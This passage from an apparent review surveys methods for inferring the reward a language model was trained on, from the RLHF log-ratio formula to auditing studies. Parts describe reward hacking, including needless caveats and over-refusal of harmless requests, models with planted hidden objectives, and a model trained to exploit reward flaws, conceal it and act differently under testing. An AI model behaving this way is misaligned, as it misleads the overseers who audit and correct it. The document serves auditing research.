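Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the starting model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$. RLHF looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The solution raises or lowers the starting model's probabilities according to reward:

$$\pi_E(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

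To see why, substitute this $\pi_E$ into the objective, which then becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi_E$. Taking logarithms gives the reward:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which response is better.

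In this section $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and the beta in softmax choice corresponds to $1/\beta$. A large penalty weight keeps the model close to its original behavior, with little influence from the reward, whereas a large softmax beta makes an agent follow its reward closely.

Suppose the starting model answers a rude message politely 20% of the time and rudely 80% of the time, and the trained model answers politely 90% of the time. The log ratios are $\ln(0.9/0.2)\approx1.50$ and $\ln(0.1/0.8)\approx-2.08$. With $\beta=0.1$, the inferred reward for politeness is 0.36 higher than for rudeness. The usual maximum entropy formula, which Yu and colleagues give, leaves out the starting model, so it does not account for how far training had to move the model. At the same scale, the difference would be $0.1\times\ln 9\approx0.22$.

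The formula assumes that training reached the exact optimum, which it rarely does. If a polite response really earns 1 more reward than an impolite one, and the starting model is polite half the time, the fully trained model would be polite 99.995% of the time. If training stops when the model is polite 90% of the time, the formula gives a difference of 0.22 instead of 1. This error would be harmless if it shrank every difference by the same factor. It may not, because the model learns from the responses it samples, so training may hardly change the probability of a response that the starting model almost never gives, however high its reward.

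### Reconstructing a toxicity reward

The first uses of inverse reinforcement learning on language models aimed to train the models rather than recover their objectives. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train models on example texts, as an alternative to predicting each next token separately. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as a training method that alternates between improving a reward and improving the model.

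Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, instead tried to recover the reward behind an already trained model. They used RLHF to reduce the toxicity of two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They then used a maximum-margin method like Abbeel and Ng's to fit a linear reward to the models' internal representations of text. The recovered rewards correctly classified 84% and 89% of test sentences as toxic or not.

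These figures are less impressive than they look, because much of the answer came from labels given to the fitting program. In each round, the program compared 50 toxic sentences with 50 non-toxic ones, from a pool of 1,500 that were already labeled. Both recovered rewards also classified sentences slightly better than the reward used in training, so they detected toxicity without reproducing the training reward's mistakes.

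Training new models on the recovered rewards gave mixed evidence. For the smaller model, the probability of a toxic response fell from 12.4% to 6.7% with the original reward and to 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to only 22.2% with the original reward, so the 22.3% with the recovered reward is only weak evidence that the recovery worked.

Sixty rounds of fitting produced 60 different rewards. Among those that were equally accurate, some gave high scores to harmless text and others gave strongly negative scores to toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. That makes sense for someone who wants a reward for training, but an auditor wants to know which one the model learned. Part of the variety is also only a shift in the overall level of the scores, which doesn't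 affect any choice.

### Concentrating on the pairs that do not fit

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, used the models' own responses as data. They trained four models of 135 million to 410 million parameters to be less toxic, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of responses, one from before training and one from after. The fitted reward should score the later response higher.

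Their method, failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A second component of the reward learns only from these failures and must separate the two items in each pair by a larger margin. The program can identify failures from its scores alone or, if labels are available, by comparing its scores with the labels.

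The table shows results for the largest model. F1 combines two kinds of classification error, and a score of 1 is perfect. AUC is the chance that the reward scores a random good response above a random bad one. The last column is a STARC distance from the training reward, where 0 is a perfect match and 2 is a complete reversal.

| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
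| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, failures found from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, failures found from its own scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels was the best classifier but was further from the training reward than either baseline. The paper's text contradicts its own table by describing this version as the closest.

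This is likely because the trained model sometimes gives the worse response by chance. A fitted reward that ranks that pair correctly is then counted as failing, and a stricter margin pushes it away from the true reward. Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of possible rewards, but not that the true reward stays in the set. They acknowledge that their method may mistake an ambiguous preference for an error.

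Even so, the recovered reward was useful for training. A model trained on it gave toxic responses about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for one trained on a standard recovered reward and 4% for one trained on the original reward.

### A posterior over objectives

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied Bayesian inference to similar pairs, so that the result shows how uncertain it is. They tested models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. The reward is a weighted sum $\theta\cdot\phi(o)$ of numbers that describe a response $o$, and the probability that the trained model's response $o^+$ beats the earlier one $o^-$ is

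$$\sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-))\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The method approximates the posterior by giving each weight its own independent bell curve.

On toxicity, the recovered reward ordered 75% of pairs correctly for Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion parameters) and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion). When the training reward was helpfulness, which is harder to define, it ordered about 73% correctly for both models.

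Bou and colleagues fed in the data in five rounds and measured how much the posterior narrowed. For Llama-3.2-1B, the logarithm of the posterior's volume was −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 for a single-round fit. That difference is spread over 2,048 weights, one for each number the model uses to describe a text, so the typical standard deviation was only about 16% smaller, though they call the gain dramatic. Splitting the data into rounds also adds no information, because exact Bayesian inference would give the same posterior from the same data in one pass.

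The framework also tests for shortcuts, where a reward depends on something irrelevant that accompanies good responses. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether this made the reward for the responses more uncertain. The reward's variance identified these responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while an ordinary toxicity classifier did barely better than chance. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with a measure of how unusual a response was compared with the training data.

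This high correlation follows largely from the formula. If the weights have standard deviations $\sigma_k$, the variance of the reward is

$$\sum_k\sigma_k^2\,\phi_k(o)^2$$

which grows as a response moves away from the average, whatever the model's objective. The test is a good alarm for unfamiliar text, but it can miss a shortcut that runs through all the data. If every trained response were shorter, for example, the posterior could become confident that the model wants brevity.

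Training a new model on the recovered reward exposed errors that accuracy on pairs would have missed. With the posterior from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", another case of optimisation exploiting errors in a reward. With posteriors from later rounds, responses stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as far as with the true reward. In a separate comparison, a reward from a single round ordered 76.0% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the 75.2% after five rounds.

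### Telling the two models apart

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, recover the log ratio without needing either model's probabilities. For each prompt they take one response from the trained model and four from the starting model, and train a network to pick out the trained model's response. The probability that it picks response $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{\exp R_\theta(x,y_i)}{\sum_j\exp R_\theta(x,y_j)}$$

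In the earlier example, suppose the observer sees one polite reply and one rude reply, and knows that each model wrote one of them. The odds that the trained model wrote the polite one are $(0.9\times0.8)/(0.1\times0.2)=36$ to 1. The logarithm of 36 is 3.58, which is the difference between the two log ratios. So a network that learns to guess correctly has learned the reward divided by $\beta$, up to a constant for each prompt.

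They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five training rewards, several of which measured general quality instead of toxicity. With 50,000 prompts, the rank correlation between recovered and true reward was between 0.81 and 0.89. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 or more throughout, but the results table doesn't support that. With 5,000 prompts, one correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

They also trained new models on the recovered rewards and asked GPT-4 to compare the responses with those of the original trained model. An indistinguishable copy would win 50% of comparisons:

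| Method | Wins against the original |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the trained model's responses | 38.5% |
| Training on the recovered reward | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 49.6% |

Direct preference optimisation learns from the same pairs without producing a separate reward. Beigi and colleagues accept that it copies behaviour slightly better, but they want a reward they can analyse.

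A sparse autoencoder, which is itself a network, rewrites the reward network's internal activity as a small number of active features. The reward becomes a sum of contributions, one from each feature. The program then flags any feature that contributes far more than usual to the reward on known examples of reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

For a reward that favoured long answers, it found 22 such features, including needless caveats and restatements. The flagged features detected hacked responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of hacking, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. Penalising these features during further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still refused 91% of harmful ones.

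The program needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking in question, although the paper describes these features as found "without being told what to look for". Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing labelled examples limits the program's use on kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

### Language models as observers

A language model can also be the observer. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave four models part of an agent's plan and a list of possible goals, in four standard planning problems such as stacking blocks. They compared the models with a program that uses landmarks, which are actions that an agent must take to reach a given goal. The program favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already done. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for most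 likely:

| Share of actions seen | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

The 67% for GPT-OSS overstates how well it did, because with so few actions it named nearly five goals on average, while the landmark program named 1.3. GPT-4o did no better after seeing the whole plan than after seeing a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on background knowledge about which goals are plausible and made little use of the actions. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best model when they ran the tests, did use the actions but still did much worse than a simple counting rule.

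Background knowledge can also help, because behaviour alone cannot separate a reward from a choice rule. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model reads an instruction alongside a demonstration and marks which parts of the state don't matter, and the learned reward must not depend on those parts. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward as a computer program, which people can read, and revises it until it explains the expert's behaviour. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) compares models that guess a user's hidden goals immediately with models that may ask questions first.

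In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), observers watch a hidden program play one of five games, then write a program to play the same way. They don't have to infer a reward. The study used 75 hidden programs and 12 observers. The best observer, GPT-5, closed 72% of the distance between a simple starting program's actions and the hidden program's, and the weakest closed 34%.

The observers could also write opponents designed to provoke informative moves. This helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game that Rahmani and colleagues compared, but often only slightly. It reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's average error from 0.26 to 0.20, and GPT-5's from 0.16 to 0.15.

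### Whether an unknown objective would show up

Recovering a toxicity reward shows that the method can work when the observer already knows which property to look for. Patel and colleagues used only prompts likely to produce toxic responses, so toxicity was the main difference within each pair. They say the reward is specific to that task and may miss the model's other preferences. For a closed model with an unknown objective, Joselowitz and colleagues advise choosing prompts that capture the property of interest, which requires the observer to suspect that property first.

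Beigi and colleagues' results are stronger evidence, because their method recovered general rewards from samples alone. The method still needs the starting model, which an outside auditor may not have. It also needs prompts on which the objective affects the responses. Suppose a model promotes a certain brand whenever a conversation turns to desserts, which happens with one ordinary prompt in 100,000. A sample of 20,000 ordinary prompts has an 82% chance of containing no such prompt.

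*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted objectives in two models through small additions that made them promote a fictional dessert brand, defend ancient astronomy or advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The models did this on relevant prompts but not on ordinary ones. The paper found the objectives by comparing the models' internal features with those of other models, and suppressing the features it found removed the behaviour completely.

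For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, along with an automated investigator to look for them. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts, which suggests that prompt selection matters at least as much as the inference that follows. Models that learned their hidden behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations.

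### Models that behave differently when tested

None of the reconstruction studies used a model trained to hide its objective. If a model recognises test prompts and answers them differently, the log ratio correctly describes its behaviour on those prompts but does not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere.

The formula allows the reward to depend on whether a prompt looks like a test, because the prompt is part of the state. An observer could therefore take prompts from ordinary use and run the starting model on the same prompts. This works only if the sample includes the situations where the model behaves badly and nothing about the collection reveals that it is a test.

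*Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that testing a model from the outside fails when the model has been trained to resist it. Its method instead trains a second persona that activates after the main response, can draw on the same internal states, and reports problems. When tested on a 70-billion-parameter model trained to exploit flaws in rewards and hide that it was doing so, the persona identified which flaw the model had exploited.

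An observer can infer the wrong objective from good behaviour even when the model conceals nothing. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether models would let someone interrupt them in a simple grid world. Some apparently safe behaviour came from the models misunderstanding the environment. An observer who assumed that they understood the environment would have wrongly inferred that they respected interruption.

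### Whether a trained model has one objective

The log-ratio formula returns a reward for any two models that can produce the same texts, so getting a reward from it is no evidence that the model is maximising anything. For example, if someone fine-tunes a model to imitate sonnets, the formula will assign higher reward to texts that rhyme, even though the training used no reward.

The formula also describes only what training changed. If a model flatters users in 60% of its responses both before and after RLHF, the log ratio gives flattery no reward. To predict the model's behaviour, an observer must also account for the starting model's habits, which come from imitating a vast number of people with different aims.

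A simple reward that predicts the model's choices on new kinds of prompts would be stronger evidence of a single objective. Patel and colleagues ran a small test of this by fitting rewards to one type of toxicity and trying them on others. A reward fitted to attacks on people's identity transferred well to obscene language, but rewards transferred less well between threats and the other types.

Rahmani and colleagues doubt that a reward is always the right thing to look for, because behaviour may come from routines, heuristics and exceptions. In one of their games, where a snake looks for food, GPT-5 inferred that the hidden program avoided unsafe moves, approached the nearest food and moved vertically when two moves were equally good. A reward could represent the first two rules naturally, but the third only breaks ties.

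*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must maximise its reward perfectly and carry its goal over to every new environment, and the observer must see everything and be able to design the environments. The paper therefore looks for representations of goals inside the model. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) looks for trade-offs between values, and suggests using models of how people infer each other's goals as another check on learned rewards.

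Beigi and colleagues reply that they don't need the exact training reward, only one that faithfully explains how the model's behaviour changed. This is a more modest aim than identifying a model's objectives, and the evidence supports it better. A developer who meant to reward accuracy but finds that training mainly rewarded caveats and length can correct the reward without knowing whether the model has a single objective.
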